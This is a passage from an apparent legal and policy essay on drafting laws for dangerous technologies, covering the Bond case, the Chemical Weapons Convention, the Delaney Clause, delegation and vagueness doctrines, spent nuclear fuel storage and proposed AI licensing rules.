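Justice Scalia, joined on this point by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the statute plainly covered Bond. He would have held that Congress had no power to apply it to her. Scalia argued that ordinary meaning can help with an unclear definition but cannot override a clear one, since otherwise definitions would be of little use. He wrote that the ruling turned a "merely broad" law into one that was "broad and unintelligible", because anyone who handles a harmful substance would have to guess how a court would see the circumstances.

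Scalia had the stronger argument about the statute's wording. Roberts put everyday meaning ahead of the statutory phrase, much as the Court had done with the stolen aeroplane in *McBoyle*. But the result in *Bond* is easier to defend as policy, because Pennsylvania already had laws against assault, harassment and reckless endangerment.

The case shows a weakness in banning everything outside a short set of permitted purposes. Petty spite is not one of the four, so the ban covers a spiteful act with a chemical as well as a gas attack. Governments negotiating with one another did not have to worry about this, because no country would demand an inspection over a minor thumb injury. The definition caused trouble only when Congress used it to define a crime with a possible life sentence. Even then, prosecutors had used the statute only a handful of times, mostly for terrorist plots or extremely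 dangerous substances.

The ruling did not interpret the Convention itself, though Roberts doubted that its drafters were interested in anything like Bond's assault. Kelle worries about the opposite mistake, reading the ban too narrowly. After Salisbury and the attack on Navalny, Kelle wanted the member countries to reaffirm that the criterion covers more than war between states, in case assassins came to treat poison as an acceptable tool. Almost anyone would call a nerve agent on a doorknob a weapon, so the two positions are compatible if courts consider how deadly the chemical is, as Roberts did.

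### Can inspectors verify a purpose?

Critics argue that a ban based on purpose will catch only people who admit what they are doing or have already attacked somebody. Inspectors can test a sample for sarin, but they can't test for intent, and a plant that makes phosphorus compounds for pesticides may look much like one that makes ingredients for nerve agents.

The requirement about types and quantities partly addresses this by letting inspectors infer purpose from things they can measure, such as how much of a chemical a country has and whether any industry there uses it. The Schedules also help, because Schedule 1 lists chemicals with so little peaceful use that a large stock is almost proof of a forbidden purpose.

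These inferences work much better for arsenals than for assassinations. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which are hard to explain, while an assassin needs a tiny amount, which any defence laboratory might hold for research on antidotes. The Convention lets a country demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Kelle doubts that such an inspection could have established who poisoned Navalny. In October 2021, 45 countries sent Russia written questions instead. Russia replied with many documents that did not answer the questions, and it accused several of the countries of misusing the treaty.

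The biological weapons treaty shows how little a definition can do without checking. It has much the same purpose test as the chemical treaty but no schedules or inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for years after joining. The chemical treaty's inspectors have at least verified the destruction of nearly all declared stockpiles. Such work needs money as well as legal authority, and *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

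### Drifting back to the list

Officials also tend to treat the Schedules as if they were the ban. A customs officer can look up a chemical on a list much more easily than they can judge what someone intends to do with it. Even the list can be hard to use, because some entries describe families of molecules, and it takes a chemist to recognise a member. Kelle notes that software could do the matching, but someone would have to develop tools that non-chemists can use routinely, and governments would have to agree on how to approve them.

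As early as 2002, Pearson's workshop noted an "unfortunate trend towards the narrowing of the scope" of the treaty. The reasons for this can be political as well as practical. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, which influences some of its positions, including on chlorine.

The United Kingdom replied in its 2003 paper that the treaty does not allow countries to limit their laws to the listed chemicals. Each must outlaw the misuse of any toxic chemical, wherever it happens, not just at plants that handle scheduled ones. Pearson supported this view on practical grounds, arguing that a country whose laws cover only the Schedules could become a safe haven for people supplying terrorists. This reading of the treaty is convincing, but it does not make the criterion any easier for a busy official to apply. The official still needs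 some reason to be suspicious, such as an odd customer or an order far larger than the buyer's business would need.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the 1998 Act repeat the treaty's purpose test and list the Schedules as they stood at the time. In September 2025, that copy of Schedule 1 still included none of the chemicals that the member countries added in 2019. Someone who made a Novichok to kill people would still be breaking American law, because the purpose test does not depend on the list.

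## What happens when a principle leaves the regulator no discretion?

TSCA requires EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to judge what a chemical is for. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, leaves the regulator much less to judge. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that a food additive causes cancer in people or animals, it may not approve the additive, however small the risk or large the benefit.

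The clause is a proviso in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, which banned any food additive until FDA issued a regulation allowing its safe use. Representative James Delaney of New York thought a general requirement of safety was too weak, because FDA had recently allowed traces of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. The Ninth Circuit's 1992 ruling on the clause, *Les v. Reilly*, quotes Delaney's complaint that the Aramite decision had opened a door to carcinogens and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked".

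FDA's parent department at first opposed a specific ban on cancer-causing additives. According to Merrill's *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988), the department dropped its opposition once Delaney's text left FDA free to interpret animal tests scientifically. The final wording forbids FDA to treat an additive as safe once it finds that eating the additive will "induce cancer" in people or animals, or that other appropriate tests show the same effect. Congress passed a nearly identical rule for colour additives in 1960 and another for residues of animal drugs in 1968.

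The clause looked unlikely to go out of date. It names no chemicals, so it covers additives that nobody had invented in 1958, and the ban expands automatically as toxicologists test more substances. Congress did foresee that the clause might fail if scientists learned how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. In 1960 Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, told a House committee that nobody knew how to do this. He promised that if scientists ever found a sound method, the department would ask Congress for the authority to set safe doses.

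### Finer instruments, wider ban

The law defines a food additive as any substance whose intended use can reasonably be expected to make it part of food, directly or indirectly. This includes chemicals that seep out of a bottle or wrapper, so the number of additives depends partly on how small a trace a chemist can find. In the 1950s laboratories typically measured such traces in parts per million, or grams per tonne of food. Later instruments could find parts per billion and, for some substances, parts per trillion, or grams per million tonnes. A wrapper that left no detectable trace in 1958 might be found twenty years later to add several chemicals to the food inside, although neither the wrapper nor the law had changed.

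Merrill (1978) reported in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* that as many as 10,000 substances in packaging, machinery and cleaning products could get into food this way. Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. According to the cosmetics industry, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, when they also knew of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The industry's examples of these substances included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein. Animal tests use very high doses because a study of a few hundred rats would otherwise miss a cancer that affected one person in 100,000.

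FDA could avoid applying the clause in some marginal cases. The definition of a food additive leaves out substances that experts generally recognise as safe, and in 1979 a court said that FDA could also leave out a chemical that migrated from a bottle in negligible amounts. In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit let FDA approve a green dye that contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

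In 1962, Congress tied part of the ban to laboratory methods when it made an exception for DES, a hormone that farmers fed to cattle. The exception allows a carcinogenic feed additive if it does not harm the animals and approved methods find no residue in the meat. Read literally, this could make a drug illegal each time FDA approved a more sensitive test. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes the view in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* that FDA may refuse an additive if no method can reliably measure residues at or above the "no residue" level, so "no residue" can mean an amount above zero.

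### Saccharin

On March 9, 1977, FDA announced that it would have to ban saccharin from food because a Canadian study had confirmed that the sweetener caused cancer in rats. Saccharin had been on sale since the early 1900s, and many diabetics relied on it. FDA had already banned its main rival, cyclamate. Merrill's 1978 article describes public disbelief and demands in Congress to change the law.

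Congress responded that November by forbidding FDA to ban saccharin for 18 months and requiring a warning label instead. It repeatedly renewed the exemption for this one popular product but left the clause unchanged. Researchers eventually concluded that the tumours arose through a process that did not apply to people, and in 2000 federal toxicologists took saccharin off their list of suspected carcinogens. Congress repealed the label requirement the same year.

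### One peanut every six years

In the 1980s FDA tried to create an exception of its own. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes how the agency replaced the principle of accepting no risk with one of accepting minimal risks. In August 1986 FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics and other products for the skin, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red.

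FDA admitted that a literal reading of the clause ruled out both approvals. It relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, which allows exceptions for trivial matters, and proposed to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial. The consumer group Public Citizen sued.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial. It cited an estimate that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer if the peanut contains the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. By that measure, the red dye was about as dangerous as one peanut every six years, and the orange dye as one every 13,000 years. The court also recognised that the clause could make people less safe. FDA has more freedom to approve dyes that do not cause cancer, so a manufacturer that cannot use a very weak carcinogen may switch to a dye that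 is poisonous in some other way and carries a greater risk.

The court nevertheless rejected the exception, "with some reluctance". For other hazards, the statute requires FDA to weigh exposure, cumulative effects and safety margins, but it simply forbids FDA to approve a dye that induces cancer. The House committee had rejected witnesses' proposals to let scientists permit minute amounts of a carcinogen. The court could also see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule for colours. People were frightened of cancer, and Delaney had said that colour additives had no value except "so-called eye appeal".

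FDA also argued that a dye posing only a trivial risk to people did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The judges replied that this would bring back the same exception under another name. They said that if the clause produced bad results, FDA should ask Congress to change it, as Flemming had promised to do.

### Grapes and raisins

The Delaney Clause caused more trouble for farming, because a pesticide residue in processed food could count as a food additive. EPA, which regulates pesticides, could allow a carcinogenic residue on raw crops after weighing the risk against the benefits. Processed food could contain the same residue at concentrations up to the raw crop's limit, but above that limit the clause applied.

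Suppose EPA allowed 10 parts per million of a carcinogenic fungicide on grapes. Grape juice with 8 parts per million would be lawful. Drying removes water but may leave the fungicide behind, so raisins from the same vineyard might contain 30 parts per million, and the Delaney clause would forbid EPA to approve that residue. Yet people might consume far more of the fungicide from fresh grapes and juice than from raisins. In a 1987 report, the National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox" and suggested that strict enforcement could remove some pesticides from use while allowing more dangerous ones that did not become concentrated in processing.

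In 1988 EPA announced that it would tolerate negligible risks, which it generally defined as one in a million or less, according to GAO. It classed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as carcinogens but kept the regulations that allowed them in foods such as raisins, tomato products and peppermint oil. The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside in 1992. EPA argued that Congress had not meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly, but the court pointed out that Aramite, which had prompted the Delaney clause, was a pesticide. The court refused to approve what EPA considered "a more enlightened system" than the one Congress had enacted.

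The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. In the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, the head of a pesticide trade association called the clause "outmoded". The ruling also threatened pesticide use on fresh produce, because EPA's policy was to cancel a pesticide's raw food limit if it could not approve the residue in processed food. When GAO reported, EPA had proposed to revoke the processed food approvals but had not yet cancelled the raw food limits.

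Congress resolved the conflict with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive. EPA now applies the same test to raw and processed food. There must be a "reasonable certainty" that a person's total exposure to the residue will cause no harm. EPA must normally apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. The bill passed both houses without a dissenting vote because it freed farmers from the clause and gave health campaigners protection for children.

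Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act's definition of byproduct material several times because it was too narrow, whereas the Delaney Clause was so broad that Congress had to make exceptions for DES, saccharin and pesticides.

### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to other food additives and to colours. In 2018 FDA used it to ban several artificial flavours that the agency considered harmless in the amounts people ate, though natural versions remained legal. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* quotes the agency's complaint that the clause "precludes FDA from using its expertise".

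Red No. 3 is a cherry-coloured dye for sweets, cakes and some medicines. The government first listed it for food in 1907, and FDA gave it permanent approval for food and swallowed drugs in 1969. Two feeding studies, published together in 1987, found thyroid tumours in male rats whose diet was up to 4% dye. In 1990 FDA relied on such evidence to end the dye's temporary approval for cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin. But the approval for food was permanent, so FDA had to revoke it separately and did not do so for 35 years.

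The Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned for a ban in 2022. California banned the dye before FDA acted, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025). FDA granted the petition in January 2025. Its order in the Federal Register (2025) gives food companies until January 15, 2027, to stop using the dye, and makers of swallowed drugs until January 18, 2028.

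FDA did not believe that Red No. 3 was giving people cancer. Its order said the tumours probably begin with a rise in a thyroid-stimulating hormone, to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no such cancers. FDA estimated that the heaviest consumers took in 0.25 milligrams of the dye per kilogram of body weight a day. Male rats showed no harmful thyroid effects at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. FDA put the margin at 210-fold, although these two figures give about 143. It concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard for colours.

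FDA revoked the dye's approval anyway, "as a matter of law". Companies and trade groups could not prevent this by citing the negative studies, the low exposure or the lack of good alternatives, because the clause makes them irrelevant once a valid test shows cancer in an animal. FDA also declined to convene an advisory committee, saying that the finding required no scientific judgement.

The clause left FDA no choice about the outcome but set no deadline for reopening an old approval. The evidence that settled the matter in 2025 had been available since the late 1980s. In practice, outsiders had to petition the agency to get a decision.

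In November 2026, after another petition, FDA (2026) also revoked its approval of methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables, because the solvent causes cancer in laboratory animals. Under the Delaney Clause, FDA did not need to estimate the risk, whereas two months earlier a court had cancelled EPA's TSCA restrictions on the same solvent over flaws in EPA's risk assessment.

FDA also withdrew approval for using methylene chloride and two other solvents to make colours from annatto, paprika and turmeric, but its reason was that companies had abandoned those uses. Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reports consumer groups' complaint that technicalities still allow carcinogens into food. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Petition* (2024) also challenged the use of solvents to decaffeinate coffee, which the November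 decisions did not address. In 1985, when FDA was still arguing that trivial risks did not count, it refused to ban methylene chloride in decaffeination.

### Safeguard or distraction?

Defenders of the clause value it because they distrust the agencies that would otherwise weigh the risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* attacked EPA's negligible-risk policy for giving a "highly politicized" agency broad discretion, and cited the agency's decisions to let farmers keep using the growth regulator Alar and the fungicide captan. Estimates of tiny risks also depend on assumptions about how a high dose in rats translates to a low dose in people, and a company with a product to protect has an incentive to press for favourable ones. An absolute rule cuts short the dispute over those assumptions, and consumers lose little when the banned product is a lipstick shade.

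Critics reply that the clause makes regulators spend their time on the wrong substances. The American Council on Science and Health (2012), an advocacy group, condemns its "misguided absolutism". Osteen argues more carefully, in *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, that a rule based only on risk stops an agency from comparing a pesticide with its alternatives, and so can raise both health risks and farming costs. Merrill explains that by the 1980s specialists had come to think that overall diet mattered to cancer rates, and that man-made chemicals in food mattered less than people had feared. Many foods also contain natural carcinogens that the clause does not cover.

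The critics are right about Red No. 3 and the two cosmetic dyes, if FDA's risk estimates are even roughly correct. The defenders' case is stronger for 1958, when nobody could estimate such risks and FDA had just let Aramite into food. It is hard to tell how many cancers the clause has prevented, because companies may have dropped additives without applying for approval. The exceptions Congress made are a poor guide to where the clause was most mistaken. Dieters and farmers had enough political influence to get relief, but the orange dye got none, even though its estimated risk was far below EPA's one-in-a-million limit for pesticides.

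The clause also depends on testing. FDA cannot find that an additive induces cancer unless someone has fed it to animals for long enough, so a thoroughly tested dye may be more vulnerable to a ban than a poorly tested one. And the clause does not apply to a substance that experts generally recognise as safe, which companies can judge for themselves. The law firm Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule on Substances* explains that FDA's proposed rule would still let companies make that judgement about food packaging materials but would generally require them to report it.

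## How much may an agency or a court fill in?

The Delaney Clause was so definite that courts refused to let FDA or EPA soften it. Most laws on dangerous technology are less definite, so agencies and courts have to fill in the gaps. American law sets three limits on this. Congress may not give away its power to legislate, an agency may not claim power that Congress never gave it, and a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. An enumerated ban seldom runs into these limits. A listing power mainly has to satisfy the rules on delegation, while a definition based on a general principle can be challenged on all three grounds.

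### What Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. In a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court held that Congress may still leave decisions to others if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. This test has been easy to pass. The Court has approved laws that told officials to recover "excessive profits" from military contractors and to license broadcasters in the "public interest". It has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the 2025 case of that name.

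The Atomic Energy Act is an extreme example of how much Congress may leave to an agency. In the 1960s Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. The Atomic Energy Commission had to find that they would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, wanted to question witnesses about a bombing attack from Cuba. The Commission refused because, it said, nobody could design a civilian plant to withstand every modern weapon, defending the country was the military's job, and much of the relevant information was secret.

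The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The judges called the Act "virtually unique" in giving an agency such broad responsibility with so few instructions. They thought Congress had used "common defense and security" to mean such things as preventing the theft of nuclear material and keeping it from disloyal people. On this reading, an applicant had to show that the plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against attack by a foreign air force. The judges thought Congress had chosen the broad wording deliberately, since it had set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to watch the new industry. Congress abolished that committee in 1977 but kept the wording. *Siegel* also shows that broad wording does not guarantee broad protection, because an agency with discretion to consider a danger may decide not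 to.

Courts sometimes narrow vague statutes. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court reviewed an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The rule cut the permitted workplace concentration from 10 parts per million to 1. The statute required OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". OSHA reasoned that because no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, it should set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

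A plurality led by Justice Stevens rejected this approach. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment, and the plurality took this to mean that OSHA must first find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. He added that without such a threshold, OSHA's power would be so sweeping that it might be unconstitutional. Justice Rehnquist would have struck down the provision because he thought Congress had avoided the hard choice. The four dissenters thought the plurality had invented the threshold.

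The dissenters were right that the words "significant risk" were not in the text. But the ruling left the statute in force and required OSHA to estimate the danger before acting. In 1987 OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with risk estimates. A court would not add an exception for trivial risks to the Delaney Clause, which was a flat ban, but four justices added a threshold to this vaguer statute.

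### Listing a drug for eighteen months

In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's power to create crimes by adding drugs to a list. Permanent listing typically took six to twelve months, but DEA also had a faster, temporary power, which it used to ban 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant known as Euphoria. Its agents then found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby.

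The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's rule can send people to prison. The Court left that question open because it thought this statute had enough restrictions to pass a stricter test. It pointed to the factors that DEA must consider and the 30-day notice. The Attorney General, whose power DEA was using, also had to consider any comments from the health secretary and make the usual findings for Schedule I, including that doctors had no accepted way to use the drug safely.

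The health secretary could veto a permanent listing but not a temporary one. The Toubys objected that this let the country's chief prosecutor define the crimes. The Court answered that the Constitution divides power among the branches of government, not among officials who all report to the President.

They also objected that nobody could appeal a temporary listing. The Court replied that this only postponed an appeal, for up to 18 months under the law at the time, and that a defendant could still challenge the listing at trial. Justice Marshall wrote in a separate opinion that the Constitution required allowing defendants to make that challenge.

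*Touby* concerned one named drug. The findings the Court relied on are much harder to make for a whole class of mostly unstudied molecules, such as the fentanyl family DEA listed under the same power in 2018. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 removed most of the doubt about that listing.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) upheld a statute that provides for technical change. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises "universal service" for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and hospitals. Congress defined universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) updates as technology advances. The FCC can change the list of services, but it must always consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether most households already buy it, whether companies are deploying it, and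 whether customers could get it at an affordable price.

The Court refused to require the fixed cap that the challengers wanted on what the FCC could collect. It asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, so that courts and the public could tell whether the agency had followed them. It added that an agency needs more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy than for narrow technical ones. Section 51 of the Atomic Energy Act appears to meet this test, because it lets the Commission add only materials that can release substantial atomic energy.

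In 2019 four justices signalled that they might revive a stricter rule on delegation. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the Court has lost interest because it has found other ways to restrain agencies.

### Old words, new technology

One of those ways is to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

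This matters when an agency applies an old definition to a new thing. Since the 1980s EPA has treated some genetically engineered microbes as new "chemical substances" under TSCA. It is at least debatable whether a living cell is a substance "of a particular molecular identity." Before 2024 EPA could defend its reading in court by showing that it was reasonable, but now it must persuade the court that the reading is the best one. EPA would have two advantages: it has held this reading for decades, and Congress left the practice in place when it rewrote much of TSCA in 2016. An agency that announces a new reading of a fifty-year-old phrase would have neither.

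Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion. A statute can expressly let the agency define a term, or can use a flexible word such as "appropriate", and the court then checks only that the agency has stayed within its bounds and reasoned properly. The Atomic Energy Act expressly lets the NRC decide what counts as a utilization facility. The NRC used that power to list SHINE's isotope machines, so its decision is easier to defend than an interpretation of the word "reactor" would be.

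The other restraint is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered EPA's 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power stations. The Clean Air Act let EPA base limits on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had usually taken this to mean cleaner equipment or methods at each plant. Under the 2015 plan, coal plants would have had to generate less or subsidise gas, wind or solar power to meet the limits. The Court held that EPA needed "clear congressional authorization" to restructure the country's energy market and did not have it.

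General wording is thus least reliable when an unforeseen technology becomes important enough to affect the whole economy, which is when its drafters might most want to rely on it. Even if the wording plainly fits, a court may doubt that Congress meant it to settle so large a matter. The reach of this "major questions doctrine" is still unsettled. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six justices held that a 1977 law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorise tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

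### Where may spent fuel go?

Storing spent nuclear fuel has raised the same question under the Atomic Energy Act. In the 1950s Congress assumed that companies would reprocess spent fuel, so the Act does not mention storing it. The reprocessing industry collapsed in the 1970s, and the permanent repository Congress later chose, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, never opened. In 2021 the NRC licensed Interim Storage Partners to store spent fuel in West Texas, far from any reactor that had produced it. Texas, which had banned such storage, sued along with Fasken Land and Minerals, a business with interests nearby.

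The NRC argued that spent fuel consists of special nuclear material, source material and byproduct material, and that the Act lets it license people to possess each of them.

The Fifth Circuit (2023) rejected this argument and cancelled the licence. It held that the Act allows such licences only for "certain enumerated purposes", such as research and the operation of licensed facilities. The list for special nuclear material ends with other uses that the Commission "determines to be appropriate", but the court read those words in light of the narrower purposes before them. The Supreme Court had read "any other self-propelled vehicle" in much the same way in *McBoyle*, holding that the phrase did not cover aeroplanes.

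This reading gives the closing words very little effect. Congress let the Commission determine which other uses were appropriate, and a court that narrows such a phrase to match the words around it turns an agency's power to list uses back into a ban limited to those the statute names. The court's reasoning is weaker where it compares spent fuel with radium-226, which the Act mentions in its provisions on byproduct material. It argued that Congress could not have meant the disposal provision to cover spent fuel, because radium has a half-life of 1,600 years and plutonium-239 one of 24,000. But a longer half-life means that the same number of atoms gives off radiation more slowly, so half-life alone is a poor proxy for danger.

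The court had a stronger argument under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, in which Congress planned for a permanent repository and, until it opened, for storage at reactors or federal sites. Congress limited one federal storage programme to 1,900 metric tons, whereas the Texas licence allowed up to 40,000. The Act also states that it does not "encourage, authorize, or require" the use of private storage away from reactors. But that wording does not forbid such storage, and the D.C. Circuit had held in 2004 that the Act left the NRC's earlier authority intact.

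The Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine as a fallback, because politicians had fought over nuclear waste for half a century. The Justice Department argued in its Supreme Court brief that the doctrine did not apply and that the plain text of the Atomic Energy Act authorised storing the waste away from reactors.

The Supreme Court reversed in June 2025 by six votes to three, without deciding who was right about the Act. It held that only parties to an NRC licensing proceeding can ask a court to review the result (SCOTUSblog, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*). Texas had only submitted comments, and the NRC had denied Fasken's request to become a party. The Court also set aside the judgment in a companion case (SCOTUSblog, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd*). The Fifth Circuit dismissed the Texas case that September (*State of Texas v. NRC*,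 2025).

The American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025) describes the question of the NRC's authority as deferred. The majority strongly hinted that it agreed with the NRC's reading, though its remarks on the question do not bind lower courts. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) notes that Justice Kavanaugh spent almost a third of the opinion defending that reading, and predicts that the same six justices will support it if the issue returns.

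Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, objected that the NRC, like a fox guarding a henhouse, decides who may become a party, and that it had turned down every request in this case. *Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (Mule, 2026) likewise criticises the Court for giving the NRC undue control over judicial review of its licences. Fasken could have asked the Supreme Court to review the refusal to admit it as a party. Still, under this ruling an agency's procedural rules can keep a disputed reading of its statute out of court for years.

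### Fair notice

Under the vagueness doctrine, which rests on the Constitution's due process guarantees, a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they like. Unlike the limits on delegation by Congress, this doctrine also binds states and towns.

A federal sentencing law shows what can go wrong when a list ends in a general principle. The law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for having a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. Its definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court tried several times to make sense of that last clause, then struck it down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015)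 because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how risky it was. The Court did not object to words such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers complained that it could not tell which goods counted. The Supreme Court upheld this purpose test. It reasoned that a business can be expected to look up the law before it acts and can often ask officials what a rule means. It added that a mistaken guess is less serious when the penalty is a fine. Requiring proof of knowledge also makes a vague law easier to uphold, as it did for the drug analogue law in *McFadden*.

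A licensing law still needs to define clearly who must apply, particularly if operating without a licence is a crime. The standard for granting the licence can be much less precise, because the applicant gets an answer before risking punishment. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people can check a list of materials to see whether they need a licence, and the Commission applies the vague test of "common defense and security" only when it considers an application.

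### Writing a power that courts will uphold

If Congress wanted an agency to control desktop machines that make DNA, including future models, it could give the agency power to regulate biotechnology "in the public interest." That power would probably satisfy the delegation test, since the Supreme Court has approved a similar standard for broadcasting. But it would be much more vulnerable to a major questions challenge the first time the agency banned a widely used machine.

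A safer statute would state that the agency may by rule forbid the sale of a type of machine. It would name the factors to consider and the finding required, for example that the machine can make the complete genome of a virus able to cause an epidemic. If Congress wanted a catch-all at the end of a list, it should say that the catch-all is not limited to things like those listed. Otherwise a court may read it the way the Fifth Circuit read the Atomic Energy Act. Under *Bond*, a statute meant to reach ordinary local crimes would also need to say so clearly.

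For emergencies, Congress could copy the procedure for temporary drug listings, with a short notice period, an expiry date and a right to contest the listing at trial. It could also require a second official's consent, as section 51 requires the President's. *Touby* suggests that this consent is not constitutionally necessary, but it would add a check on hasty or self-interested decisions.

Congress cannot reserve for itself a veto over executive decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house could not cancel such a decision by resolution, and two weeks later it affirmed a ruling against a veto that required both houses. These rulings cast doubt on the two-house veto in section 54 of the Atomic Energy Act. The thirty-day wait in section 51 avoids this problem because Congress can use the time to pass an ordinary law.

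Requiring an agency to make more findings before it acts makes the delegation easier to defend in court, but it also makes each rule easier to overturn, because the agency must support every finding with evidence. EPA lost its asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* because the court found this kind of support lacking, not because Congress had delegated too much. Drafters should therefore require findings that the agency can make with the data available when a new technology appears.

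### Applying these limits to AI

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how two possible AI policies would fare in court. One would require a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a powerful model. The other would classify dangerous AI research, much as the Atomic Energy Act makes weapons data secret from the start.

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law for either. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator can regulate it in aircraft, but they find no agency with authority over the development of advanced models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets voluntary standards and cannot penalise anyone. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged the order in court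 before President Trump revoked it, but Mark and Scher consider the Act too risky a basis for restricting the release of models. They have no doubt that a licensing scheme would raise a major question, citing more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. The new law would have to make clear that the agency could impose restrictions of that kind, but it would not have to spell out each one.

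They also worry about delay. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review before publication, then 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, then up to 90 days in a second review. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires separate approval, which they say can take 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 with the last review included. By then the models that prompted the rule may be out of date. An agency that skipped the research to save time could lose in court, because judges strike down rules that are arbitrary or that ignore an important part of the problem.

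Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. Congress can do so, but notice and comment help an agency gather the evidence a court will later look for. *Touby* also relied partly on procedural restrictions when it upheld the drug law. A temporary power that expires unless the agency completes an ordinary rule would provide most of the speed of an exemption with less legal risk.

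Free-speech law may also limit AI rules, though it seldom affects rules on solvents or plutonium. If courts treat a model's code or output as speech, a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher think a well-designed scheme could meet those conditions. They are less hopeful about classifying research, because to block a publication the government must generally show that the publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the *Progressive* case, the government could cite the known effects of hydrogen bombs, but Mark and Scher thought in September 2025 that it had no comparable evidence about AI.

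## When does a list cost less than a principle?

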